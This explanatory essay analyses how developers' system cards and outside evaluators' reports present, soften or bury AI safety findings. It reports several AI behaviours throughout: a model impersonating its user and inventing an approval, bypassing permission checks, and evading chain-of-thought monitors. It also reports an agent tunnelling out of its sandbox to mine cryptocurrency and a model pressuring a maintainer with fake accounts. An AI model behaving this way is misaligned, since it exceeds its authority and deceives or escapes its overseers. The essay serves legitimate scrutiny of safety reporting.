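How much a reader misses by skipping an appendix depends on what the developer puts there, and readers have to check the contents list to find out. The appendix in the September card contains only the questions for the model welfare interviews and the list of blocked web addresses, so a reader who skips it misses no alarming result. In April, Anthropic put its results on harmful requests in an appendix, and a reader who skipped it would have missed a whole area of safety testing.

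A more important appendix, in the August risk report, describes how Anthropic monitors its models' work inside the company. The contents list places its "Important limitations" section more than 80 pages into the document. The main part of the misalignment chapter also has a section on limitations, but its entries cover hidden abilities, sudden changes and evaluation awareness, and none of them mentions monitoring.

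The monitoring supports one of the most reassuring statements in the September summary. On page 4, Anthropic reports that it found no instances of overtly malicious actions, long-term strategic deception, or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). To judge how well the monitoring supports this statement, a reader has to reach page 94, follow a reference to the risk report's appendix, and read past the description of the monitoring to the part about its limits.

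## How technical wording makes a finding sound routine

Even accurate technical wording can make it harder for readers who reach the right page of a system card to recognise an alarming finding. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains several examples, and its February card for Claude Opus 4.6 contains another.

### Rates and counts

In the September summary, Anthropic reports that the model worked around restrictions in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", meaning individual outputs from the model. These cases include the invented approval for a deletion and one in which the model impersonated its user. A helper agent had refused to post a code review because the user hadn't asked for it directly. The model started a new helper with an instruction that began "I am", followed by the user's name. In it, the model claimed that the user had written the review.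 The user had only typed "post". Auto mode, which automatically screens the model's actions, blocked the command.

Anthropic's figure of 0.01% means up to 100 cases per million completions. For the rarest behaviours, such as planning to launch agents with their permission checks switched off, the ceiling is 0.001%, or ten per million. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of completions next to either rate, so a reader can't work out how many cases there were. The totals in this table are invented.

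| Completions monitored | Most cases at 0.01% | Most cases at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 10,000 |

For 10 million completions, "fewer than 0.01% of completions" and "up to 1,000 times" mean the same thing, but the first sounds negligible and the second sounds serious. The count is just as misleading by itself, because 1,000 cases in 10 million completions is a far lower rate than 1,000 in 20,000. Both figures are also upper limits, so the real number could be much lower.

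The choice of denominator also affects how rare a violation sounds. In most completions, the model meets no restriction it could work around. If one in 1,000 completions includes a restriction, a rate of 0.01% across all completions could mean that the model works around as many as 10% of the restrictions it meets. A long task can also take hundreds of completions. If each task takes 200, and each completion has an independent 0.01% chance of a violation, about 2% of tasks will include at least one violation.

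Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic gives both a percentage and the counts behind it. In a test of attacks on the model while it operated a computer, it reports a success rate of 0.07%, or two successes in 2,800 attempts. Readers can see how little evidence there is, and Anthropic notes that the difference from Opus 5, which had five successes, could be noise. Anthropic may have left out the total for internal monitoring because that would show how heavily it uses its own models, but it could still have given a rounded figure or the number of confirmed cases.

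### Severity labels

Developers usually rate the severity of their own incidents. Anthropic's reasons for calling the September sandbox incident "low severity" were all about the model's conduct, including that it was open about what it did, used no hacking techniques such as faking credentials, and didn't seem to be looking for weaknesses. Anthropic gave no reasons based on what the flaw made possible, such as running any code. The outside partner also considered the incident fairly minor, calling it a borderline case rather than a severe breach. But a reader who sees only "low severity" in the summary doesn't know what the rating measures.

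Labels can also make a statement sound broader than it is. Anthropic writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and "critical" is a category in Anthropic's framework. Someone who skims the sentence may conclude that nobody has found a jailbreak, but it doesn't rule out less severe ones.

In *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*, the information-design specialist Edward Tufte makes a similar complaint about the red, yellow and green ratings common in government. The ratings leave out the numbers, and readers can't tell how anyone chose the boundaries between colours. One leaked slide about the war in Iraq had a green dot, meaning "routine", beside the words "unorganized spontaneous mass civil conflict". Tufte recommends giving the evidence first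 and the judgement separately.

### Comparisons with a worse model

Comparing a bad result with a worse one can make it sound better. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. With extra safeguards on, 12.8% of attempts by a new and stronger automated attacker succeeded. Anthropic describes this as "the lowest of any model with safeguards enabled", and the figure for Fable 5 was 34.1%. But the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, so about 1,000 attacks succeeded, with at least one success in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

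Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 is slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass human approval, "though still below Mythos 5". To its credit, it includes the unfavourable comparison with Opus 5. It also has a good reason to compare models, because the scores in its automated audit depend on which scenarios the audit includes and mean little in isolation. Comparisons can show whether a new model is better than an old one, but not whether either is good enough. When all the models share a problem, as with guessing passwords, a comparison shows no change.

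### Neutral headings and familiar words

One heading in the alignment chapter is "Chain-of-thought controllability". The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and developers monitor it for signs of trouble. "Controllability" here means that the model can control what appears in its own reasoning, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. But the word sounds like something a safety team would want. Alibaba researchers also used a bland heading, "Safety-Aligned Data Composition", for the section that described unauthorised cryptocurrency mining by their ROME agent.

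Familiar words with a technical meaning can be more confusing than jargon, because readers don't realise they need to look them up. In the September summary, Anthropic reports that the "helpful-only variant" of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for its "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold" in a test of influence campaigns. It adds that the test "appears saturated" and the result is "inconclusive".

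"Helpful-only" means a version of the model without safeguards, though the term sounds friendly. "Saturated" means that models score so close to the top that the test can no longer measure improvement. In plainer words, a version of the model without safeguards manipulated simulated people well enough to score in a range that Anthropic associates with danger, on a test that may now be too easy. "Inconclusive" is a fair description, since simulated people may be easier or harder to manipulate than real ones, but many readers will take it to mean that nothing much happened.

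### Judging findings one at a time

In the February card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, including the model's ability to conceal sabotage and "overly agentic behavior" when using a computer. The quoted phrase roughly means doing more than the user has authorised. Anthropic added that "none rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment". "None" applies to each finding separately, so a reader might still wonder what the findings mean together.

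Small findings can add up. To use invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem, and then learns of five findings, each twice as likely if the problem exists. Any one of them alone raises the chance to about 2%, which hardly seems worth mentioning. All five together raise it to about 24% if they are independent, but to much less if they share one harmless cause, such as a model that is too eager to finish its tasks. Reassuring findings should count as well. Someone has to assess all the findings together, because judging each one separately doesn't show how they combine.

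*Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, a newsletter post about the Opus 4.6 card, lists better concealment of sabotage, overly agentic behaviour and signs that the model behaves worse when it is less aware of being tested, and complains that the pattern has gone "surprisingly unanalyzed". *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes the narrower complaint that Anthropic did not analyse the root cause of the overly agentic behaviour.

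Anthropic did publish some analysis of the pattern, so the claim that nobody analysed it goes too far. The February summary includes an overall comparison, in which Opus 4.6's rate of misaligned behaviour was about as low as its predecessor's. In a separate report on sabotage risk, Anthropic also concluded that the model didn't have dangerous coherent goals and wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence. People can reasonably disagree with that judgement, but they need to know to look for it in another document.

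The September card is better in this respect. It gives an overall rating for misalignment risk, and Anthropic offers one explanation for several findings. The model bypassed approval slightly more often than Opus 5 but probed its limits unprompted slightly less. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model was overeager to finish tasks rather than trying to gain control.

### The Columbia slide

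Several of these problems appeared together on one slide about the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, foam insulation broke off during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. While the crew was in orbit, Boeing engineers prepared three quick reports for NASA officials, who had to decide whether to investigate the damage further. The officials concluded that Columbia was not in danger, but it broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

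In *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint*, Tufte went line by line through the most important slide, which was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". An official could easily have taken this to mean that the engineers had overestimated the damage to the tiles protecting the shuttle. According to Tufte, "conservatism" referred to the choice of models for predicting damage, not the damage itself.

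Below the title, the slide had 11 short sentences arranged in a hierarchy with six levels. Near the bottom, the engineers noted that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database". The final bullet, another level down, gave the sizes as "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test". The "ramp" was the source of the foam, so the debris was about 640 times as large as the pieces in the tests behind the model, which made the model's predictions close to worthless. (Later analysis put the figure at 400.) The engineers had disclosed the decisive fact, but officials had to read to the last bullet and do the division themselves to see it.

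Tufte also found that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in a test to enough damage to kill everyone aboard. He proposed the title "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" for the slide.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reprints much of this analysis. The investigators found it easy to understand how a senior manager could read the slide without realising that lives were at stake. They also described how information gets "rolled-up" as each level of an organisation shortens what it received from the level below. The engineers' briefing took 40 minutes even after heavy cuts, and the board found that senior mission managers then got a three-minute version. Relay readers do something similar when they summarise a system card's summary.

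A better slide might not have saved the crew. The managers had already turned down the engineers' request for images of the wing, and recordings of their meetings show the chair rushing to conclude that the flight was safe. Worried e-mails between engineers never reached the managers. But the slide shows that specialists can write down the most important fact in an analysis and still reassure the people who have to act on it.

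### An experiment with truthful but complicated reports

The Columbia engineers had no apparent reason to mislead anyone. In *Complex Disclosure* (2018), Jin, Luca and Martin studied what happens when someone reporting a fact has a reason to obscure it but isn't allowed to lie.

The main sessions had 294 participants and took place in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of a session's 30 rounds, the computer paired people at random and made one the sender and the other the receiver. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and chose how many numbers to use in reporting it, from 1 to 20. If the sender chose one, the receiver saw the secret number itself. If the sender chose 20, the receiver saw 20 positive and negative numbers that added up to the secret number, and had 60 seconds to guess it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess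 was high.

In theory, complexity shouldn't help senders much, because of what economists call "unraveling". Someone with a 10 will report it plainly, because any doubt can only lower the receiver's guess. Receivers can then assume that a complicated report hides a 9 at most, so people with a 9 will want to report plainly too. The same reasoning applies to 8, then 7, and so on, until only people with a 1 have nothing to gain from a simple report.

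Senders instead used more than five numbers in about 57% of rounds. When the secret number was 1 or 2, they used 15 or more numbers over 70% of the time. When it was 9 or 10, they used five or fewer over 70% of the time. The table shows the average guess for reports of different lengths, and what people estimated after the game was the average secret number behind such reports.

| Numbers in the report | Average secret number | Average guess | Average people said they expected |
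|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| 6–10 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| 11–15 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 16–20 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Receivers guessed too high when reports were longest. Only a small part of this error came from rounds in which the receiver ran out of time and the computer guessed at random. After every round, both players learned the secret number, the report's length and the guess. Receivers' mistakes on complicated reports shrank over the session but didn't disappear, and their size did not differ significantly from that in separate sessions without feedback. Senders learned to hide the worst number more. When they had a 1, the average length of their reports rose from 14.5 numbers in the first ten rounds to 16.0 in the last ten.

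The last column is the most surprising because people knew that long reports usually meant low numbers, and even thought the numbers were lower than they were, yet they guessed higher when they had a long report in front of them. In the 2018 draft, Jin and colleagues blamed overconfidence. On a later test of adding up 20 numbers, 72.5% of people thought they had got at least three of four questions right, but only 63.8% had. If receivers trusted their own arithmetic too much, they would give too little weight to the report's length as a warning.

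Naivety about why senders used long reports could explain the guesses almost as well as overconfidence. Jin and colleagues rejected naivety in the draft because it didn't fit people's stated beliefs, but they allow for either explanation in the abstract of the published *Complex Disclosure* (2022). Warning readers of system cards that developers can hide bad news in technical language may help if the readers are naive, but overconfident readers may agree with the warning and still misread the next card.

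Unlike receivers in this game, a specialist can spend days on a system card and ask colleagues about it. But the receivers always had everything they needed to find the right answer, whereas nobody can turn "fewer than 0.01%" into a number of cases without the total. The senders also had no innocent reason to use 20 numbers. Developers often need technical language for good results as well as bad ones, so readers can't assume that a difficult paragraph hides something. The experiment shows that truthful complexity can mislead people who expect it, but gives no reason to think that developers choose their wording for that purpose.

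### What plain retellings leave out

Anthropic could reasonably reply that its technical wording is accurate and that plain versions often aren't. For example, the newsletter post about Opus 4.6 repeatedly summarises Anthropic's verdict as "doesn't rise to concerning levels", once in quotation marks, but the card's summary refers to levels that "affected our deployment assessment". These differ because, as the post later argues, a company can be concerned about something and still release the model.

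Plain retellings also tend to leave out the conditions of a test. The stronger attacker succeeded in 56.9% of its attacks on Fable 5.1 with the extra safeguards off. But it had trained on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic used for the test, which real attackers couldn't do, and all the successes were against the fallback model, not Fable 5.1 itself. Shortening this result to "Most attacks on Claude work" would make it alarming and omit those conditions. Many retellings of Claude Opus 4's attempted blackmail left out that it happened in a fictional scenario.

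Technical wording can also make a finding sound worse than it does in the full account. Anthropic's September summary refers to the model "launching subagents with permission checks disabled", but in the one case Anthropic describes in detail, auto mode blocked the attempt.

These are good reasons to keep the test conditions in a plain version, but they don't show that the wording has to be technical. Anthropic sometimes uses plain words, as when it labels one of its measures of training "Lying about its own work". It could have described the password guessing just as directly: "When we showed our models a login screen on a simulated computer and gave them no password, every one of them tried to guess it, every time." That sentence includes the test conditions, and readers can understand it without knowing what "credential-seeking" means.

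## What happens when the finding is in an outside evaluator's separate report

An outside partner discovered the September sandbox incident, but Anthropic wrote the account of it and chose the label "low severity". An evaluator that publishes a separate report can choose the wording and often the publication date. It also has to find its own readers, because many people who open a system card will never look for a second document.

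### Who controls the words and the date

Outside results reach the public in three main ways. The developer can summarise or quote them in its card, or use the card to refer readers to a report on the evaluator's website. The evaluator can also publish alone, sometimes months later.

| | Who writes it | Who picks the date | Can the developer review or edit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result inside the card | The developer, sometimes quoting the evaluator | The developer | Yes, fully |
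| Separate report alongside the card | The evaluator | Often both, since it comes out around the launch | Depends on their agreement |
| Report by the evaluator alone | The evaluator | The evaluator | Depends on the terms of access |

An evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer can attach conditions. Readers can't tell what those conditions were unless the evaluator or the developer discloses them.

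### Results inside the developer's card

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, included advice from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, against deploying an early version of the model inside or outside the company. Apollo had found that this version schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic added that it had since dealt with a fault in the early version. TechCrunch made Apollo's advice its headline the same day.

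Reporters could easily cover the advice because it was a plain recommendation from a named outsider, and they could see why it mattered without understanding Apollo's tests. But it was also easy to misread, since the advice was about a version that Anthropic never released.

The 2025 card included Apollo's conclusion, but the September 2026 summary included only Anthropic's opinion that METR's testing was consistent with the company's own view.

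A developer's editing seems to preserve an outside evaluator's numbers better than its verdicts. For the Opus 4.6 card, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how often the model could tell that it was in an evaluation. The model was right 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, repeats all four figures as evidence that models are getting harder to test.

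### How Anthropic's summary drifted from Eleos's findings

Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might have welfare that matters morally, assessed Claude Mythos Preview for the model's April 7, 2026 system card. The next day, Anthropic corrected its account of the findings in two places "to reflect the most recent version of their report". Anthropic had probably been working from an earlier draft. The changelog doesn't include the old wording, so anyone who read the card on the first day would have to compare the two versions to see what changed.

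Eleos's findings are about welfare rather than danger, but the corrected card allows an unusually direct comparison because it contains both Anthropic's summary of them and, 33 pages later, Eleos's own list of key findings. Anthropic writes that Eleos found the model less suggestible than "past models", but Eleos's list mentions only one past model, Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic and Eleos differ more on whether the model's statements about itself match what it does. Anthropic reports that the two tend to correlate well, and that Eleos's assessment "(in our view) largely corroborates" its own findings. But Eleos found that, among harmless tasks, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices. Anthropic's summary of Eleos's report omits this, as well as the finding that the model would decline many requests for "corporate positivity-speak" if told that the user didn't care whether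 they got done.

In fairness, Anthropic qualified its wording with "in our view" and "largely". Eleos also tested two intermediate versions of the model, and Anthropic had other evidence for its claim. Readers could check the summary only because Anthropic printed Eleos's list. But even after the correction, a reader who stopped at the overview would have thought the outside evaluators agreed with Anthropic more than they did.

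### Separate reports that come out around the launch

On August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, METR published a report about the model on its own website. OpenAI's card had a shorter account of the results. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes. It concluded that the model was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk in the ways METR had considered.

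In the same report, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR added that the other reports on its website had not required such approval. Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed METR's conclusions. Still, the approval requirement is some reason to put less weight on the absence of bad news in the report.

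Publishing an evaluation separately doesn't guarantee its independence. Apollo's much harsher judgement appeared in a document that the developer controlled, while METR's reassuring one was published on METR's own website with the developer's approval. Two cases can't show which arrangement is usually more candid, but they do show that where a report is published is a poor guide to its candour.

On November 5, 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days later. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch story that introduced them as the company's first release since the METR report. Because the report was separate, a reporter with an hour to write about the launch could mention a safety concern without finding it in the system card.

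Other launch stories put the improvements in their headlines. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, both led with the model's skill at finding software flaws. Mowshowitz went further than any of them by comparing METR's estimate with the judgement in Anthropic's card, which required reading both documents within a few days.

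### Reports that the evaluator publishes alone

Some findings can't be in the card because they are discovered after it is published. Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5 in June 2026. In July, AISI discovered that models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people during its cybersecurity tests, and published an incident report on August 4. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

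On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the incident had happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The two organisations evidently coordinated the date, since Anthropic mentions that its post is coming out alongside AISI's. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have known they were in a test.

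The disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the newer models, because the improvement should carry over to ordinary use if training explains it, but may not if evaluation awareness does. A summary of AISI's work in Anthropic's card could easily have reported the agreement and left out the dispute. Because there were two documents, XenoSpectrum could build a story around both.

A later report can also bring readers back to a model that has dropped out of the news. About five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI reported that a newer version had completed both of its simulated networks for testing cyberattack skills, the second of which no model had completed before. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) covered the result as a separate story. It would have been very hard to write that story from the April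 card, which covered an earlier version.

An evaluator that publishes its own report still depends on the developer, who can refuse access next time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, four weeks after AISI's incident report, without letting AISI test it first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern in the British government. The lack of access probably explains why the September alignment chapter, unlike June's, has no heading for AISI's tests.

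The order of events doesn't show that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its candour. The company might have worried about AISI's test set-up, which had given a model without its usual cyber safeguards access to the real internet. Whatever Anthropic intended, the episode gives other evaluators a reason to wonder what consequences they might face for an embarrassing report. AISI doesn't seem to have stopped publishing criticism as a result. It tested Mythos 5.2 before release and later published unflattering results that named the model.

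Even a fully independent report may miss a problem if the evaluator has only shallow access to the model. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to see inside models, because a deceptive model that recognises a test could look harmless from the outside.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2

The November card and AISI's December report both cover evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2, and they give very different numbers.

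In Anthropic's automated audit of the model's behaviour, a judge model scored evaluation awareness from 1 to 10 using readings of the model's internal activity. A score of 6 or more meant the readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports from the card that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

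AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on December 2, 23 days after the 5.2 card. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, the model considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Section 6.5.7 of the card had already covered AISI's testing of the model, but the work now had a separate document with its own publication date.

Anthropic's 43% and AISI's 96% measure different things, so the gap between them isn't evidence that Anthropic played the problem down. If a model considers that it might be in a test but acts as it would have anyway, that run would count towards AISI's 96% but shouldn't count towards Anthropic's 43%. The two organisations also used different scenarios, and some may have looked more like tests than others.

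The lower number is arguably more worrying, because it refers to awareness that affected what the model did, but the higher number is much easier to understand and repeat. Neither shows how the model would behave if it didn't suspect it was being tested. This is one of cheema's two complaints about the card: Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness lowers its confidence, but gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The other is that confusing wording and incomplete results make it hard to tell how common the awareness is. The post appeared on the forum LessWrong three days after the card and received a score of only 2 and no comments.

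The launch coverage did mention the subject. Below the headline about bug hunting, Pogorelec reported that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's separate report did not guarantee the subject a headline either. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story that appeared within a day, has a title about models doing "mental arithmetic" and evading monitors, and gives the 96% figure only in its fifth paragraph.

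### A second chance to notice, and a record in pieces

A separate report gives people another opportunity to notice a finding. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 50 people read the card and each has a 2% chance of catching the finding, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. The evaluator's report has only 20 readers, but each has a 5% chance because it is shorter and more focused, so the chance that at least one catches the finding is also 64%. If the two groups are independent, the chance that somebody catches it is 1 − 0.36 × 0.36, or about 87%.

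The calculation assumes that both documents contain the whole finding. Some findings look alarming only when someone puts two documents together, as Mowshowitz did with METR's estimate and Anthropic's judgement. Suppose each of the 50 card readers has a 2% chance of noticing the half in the card, and a 10% chance of also reading the other report and noticing the half there. Each then has a 0.2% chance of seeing the problem, and there is only about a 10% chance that any of the 50 does.

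By the end of October, the full record on Mythos 5 was spread across five documents: the June card, AISI's August incident report, Anthropic's August risk report and the two analyses of October 23. A customer who downloaded the card in June and read nothing else would not have known that the model later attacked a real software project.

Sometimes readers can't match the evaluator's report to the developer's system card. In its December report, AISI included results for a model it called DERWENT without disclosing who had made it, according to 凤凰网. AISI may have had to agree to this to publish anything, and the results still help people follow the general trend. But outsiders can't compare them with the developer's card, and the developer faces no public questions about them.

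An evaluator can also bring together findings that were published separately. AISI's December report covers other organisations' findings as well as its own tests. 凤凰网 used it to tell readers in one paragraph that Google DeepMind had acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, that OpenAI had reported a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra, and that METR had found no evidence of successful tampering with that model's reasoning. Anyone relying on the original documents would have had to follow at least three organisations.

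AISI had warned in May that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the December post, reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could each have published a candid system card about its own model without reporting that trend.

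## How buried findings came to light in three cases

On December 31, 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba published a report describing how an AI agent had opened a hidden connection out of its sandbox and used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Hardly anyone outside Alibaba seems to have noticed for 65 days. Anthropic published surprising findings about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, both in much longer documents, and people were discussing them almost immediately. Length can't explain the difference, because the Alibaba report was the shortest of the three documents but took the longest to get attention.

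### ROME and the 65 days

*Let It Flow* (2025), by Weixun Wang and 89 co-authors, is a technical report for people who train AI agents rather than a system card. Most of it covers software for running many sandboxes, methods of preparing training data and a new training algorithm. The team trained a model, ROME, to show that these work. In the abstract, the team gives ROME's scores on two tests of programming and computer work but doesn't mention the incident.

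The incident is described on page 15, in a section about a page long. Early one morning, the firewall of Alibaba's cloud service flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. The violations included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. But the violations recurred over several runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

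In the most striking case, the agent set up a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection opened from inside a protected network that lets a computer outside send commands back in. Firewalls mainly block connections from outside, so one opened from inside can get around them. The team also found that graphics processors meant for training were mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked the agent for the tunnel or the mining, and its tasks required neither.

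Anyone reading the report in order would not have expected to learn on page 15 that an agent had got out of its sandbox. In the introduction, the team credits its software with "strong sandbox isolation". A few pages later, it explains that each sandbox has its own limits on network access, and that any damage an agent does to the sandbox's files stays inside. The section's bland heading didn't mention the escape.

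The team doesn't seem to have been hiding anything. It called the behaviour unanticipated and troubling, and ended the section by asking for "sustained community attention" to it. The passage was in the first version of the report, so the January revision doesn't explain the delay. If anything, the revision gave people a second reason to open the document. Publishing on New Year's Eve probably added to the delay, but a holiday accounts for only a few of the 65 days.

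On March 6, 2026, Alexander Long, who runs the AI research company Pluralis, posted a screenshot of the passage on X, calling it an "insane sequence of statements" hidden in a technical report. The post got 1.7 million views, according to *Alibaba's AI Agent Mined Crypto Without Permission* (2026), and Ryan Adams, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency media company Bankless, picked it up within hours. Some people may have read the passage earlier and told no one, or too few people to leave a trace, so the article's claim that nobody had noticed it is too strong.

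People who had never heard of a reverse SSH tunnel understood from the team's own sentences that something was wrong, so Long didn't have to put the passage into plainer words. Technical wording can make a finding sound routine, but here the larger obstacle was probably that so few people had seen the page. The screenshot showed the passage without the 30 or so pages around it, and Long added a comment explaining how to take it.

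### What the news stories changed

Reporters followed quickly. On March 7, Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* called the report "new", although it was more than two months old. The next day, The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) gave the correct months of publication and revision, and credited Long with bringing the passage to wide attention.

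Some stories added a motive. The team had called the behaviour "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use" during training, without explaining what the agent was trying to achieve. The Block took this to mean that the agent had apparently decided more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* rejected the idea of a conscious decision, but still presented the mining as a way to get a higher score in training. It also said that nobody knew what had triggered the mining, which is closer to what the team had reported.

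Semafor's short item, *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026), left out more. It said that the agent, ROME, "attempted" to start mining, alarms went off and it "was stopped". But the team had reported that the mining did use up the team's processors, and that the violations kept recurring before anyone worked out the cause. Semafor made the containment sound quicker than it was. It also connected the story to the theory that AIs with very different goals will all tend to seek resources and power, which made the agent sound more purposeful than the evidence supported.

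Semafor quoted Axios, and The Block traced the attention back to Long, so a count of news outlets would overstate how many people had found the passage independently.

### Did the agent do it?

Axios, The Block and Semafor didn't mention that outsiders had proposed other explanations. The most important is that malicious code from outside was responsible. The agent could have installed a software package that a criminal had tampered with, and the package could have opened the tunnel and started the mining. The traffic would still have coincided with the agent running code, and the logs would still show the agent starting the steps that, in the team's words, "led to these network actions".

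The tunnel gives some support to this explanation, because a way into Alibaba's cloud would be very useful to an outside attacker but of little use to an agent already running inside it. The attacker could also spend the cryptocurrency, whereas it isn't obvious what a coding agent would do with it.

But the researchers had the logs, and they considered an outside attack before concluding that the agent was responsible. *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, prompted a debate about how much weight this deserved. One commenter couldn't imagine competent researchers missing an attack through the agent's inputs or an employee mining on the side, while another easily could. The report omits details that might settle the matter, such as the commands the agent ran, the packages it installed and who owned the computer at the other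 end of the tunnel.

The model may not have been ROME. As another commenter pointed out, the report describes the incident in the part about preparing data, before the part about training. To prepare that data, the team recorded other models, including Claude and a larger Alibaba model, carrying out tasks for ROME to learn from. One of those models may have caused the incident. But the team also writes about "RL optimization", the trial-and-error stage of ROME's own training, so the model could also have been ROME.

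The discussion also includes a quote from a post on X that a commenter attributed to Alibaba. According to the quote, a model assigned to investigate unusually high processor use on a server "went off-script" and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. If that is right, the agent was staging evidence for its own investigation, not trying to make money. The news stories would then be wrong about its motive, though it would still have done something nobody authorised. The quoted part doesn't explain the tunnel.

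The report is good evidence that code run by an AI agent caused the traffic. It is much weaker evidence that the agent meant to mine cryptocurrency, and weaker still that it wanted resources for some further purpose. One reader objected to the terms "confirmed" and "instrumental reasons" in the title of the LessWrong post. Long's post brought the finding a very large audience but added no evidence about what had happened. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment from Axios or The Block.

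### Mythos Preview and the sandwich

The sandbox escape in Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview made the news immediately. In a test, a simulated user told the model to try to break out of a secure sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model found a way onto the internet and sent the message. Then, without being told to, it posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

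Anthropic described the escape in the main text and added in a footnote that the researcher learned of it from an unexpected email while eating a sandwich in a park. Many people were already reading the passage that the footnote was attached to. The sandwich detail turns a test result into a scene that people can picture and repeat, though it has no bearing on how dangerous the model is.

Another footnote limits what the incident shows, but it was much less likely to be repeated, because a qualification makes a story longer and less exciting. The most important qualification is in the main text, where Anthropic explains that the user had asked the model to escape. Without that fact, a test of the model's ability sounds like a rebellion. The model did publish its method on its own initiative, which is worrying for a different reason, because it suggests that a model may go beyond a task it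 has already completed.

Reporters also had a reason to look for this kind of finding from Anthropic. The company was keeping the model from general release largely because of its hacking skill, and a story about the model hacking its way out of a sandbox illustrated that concern. Reporters had no similar reason to search Alibaba's report, which was about how well ROME and the training software worked.

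### Fable 5 and the hidden safeguard

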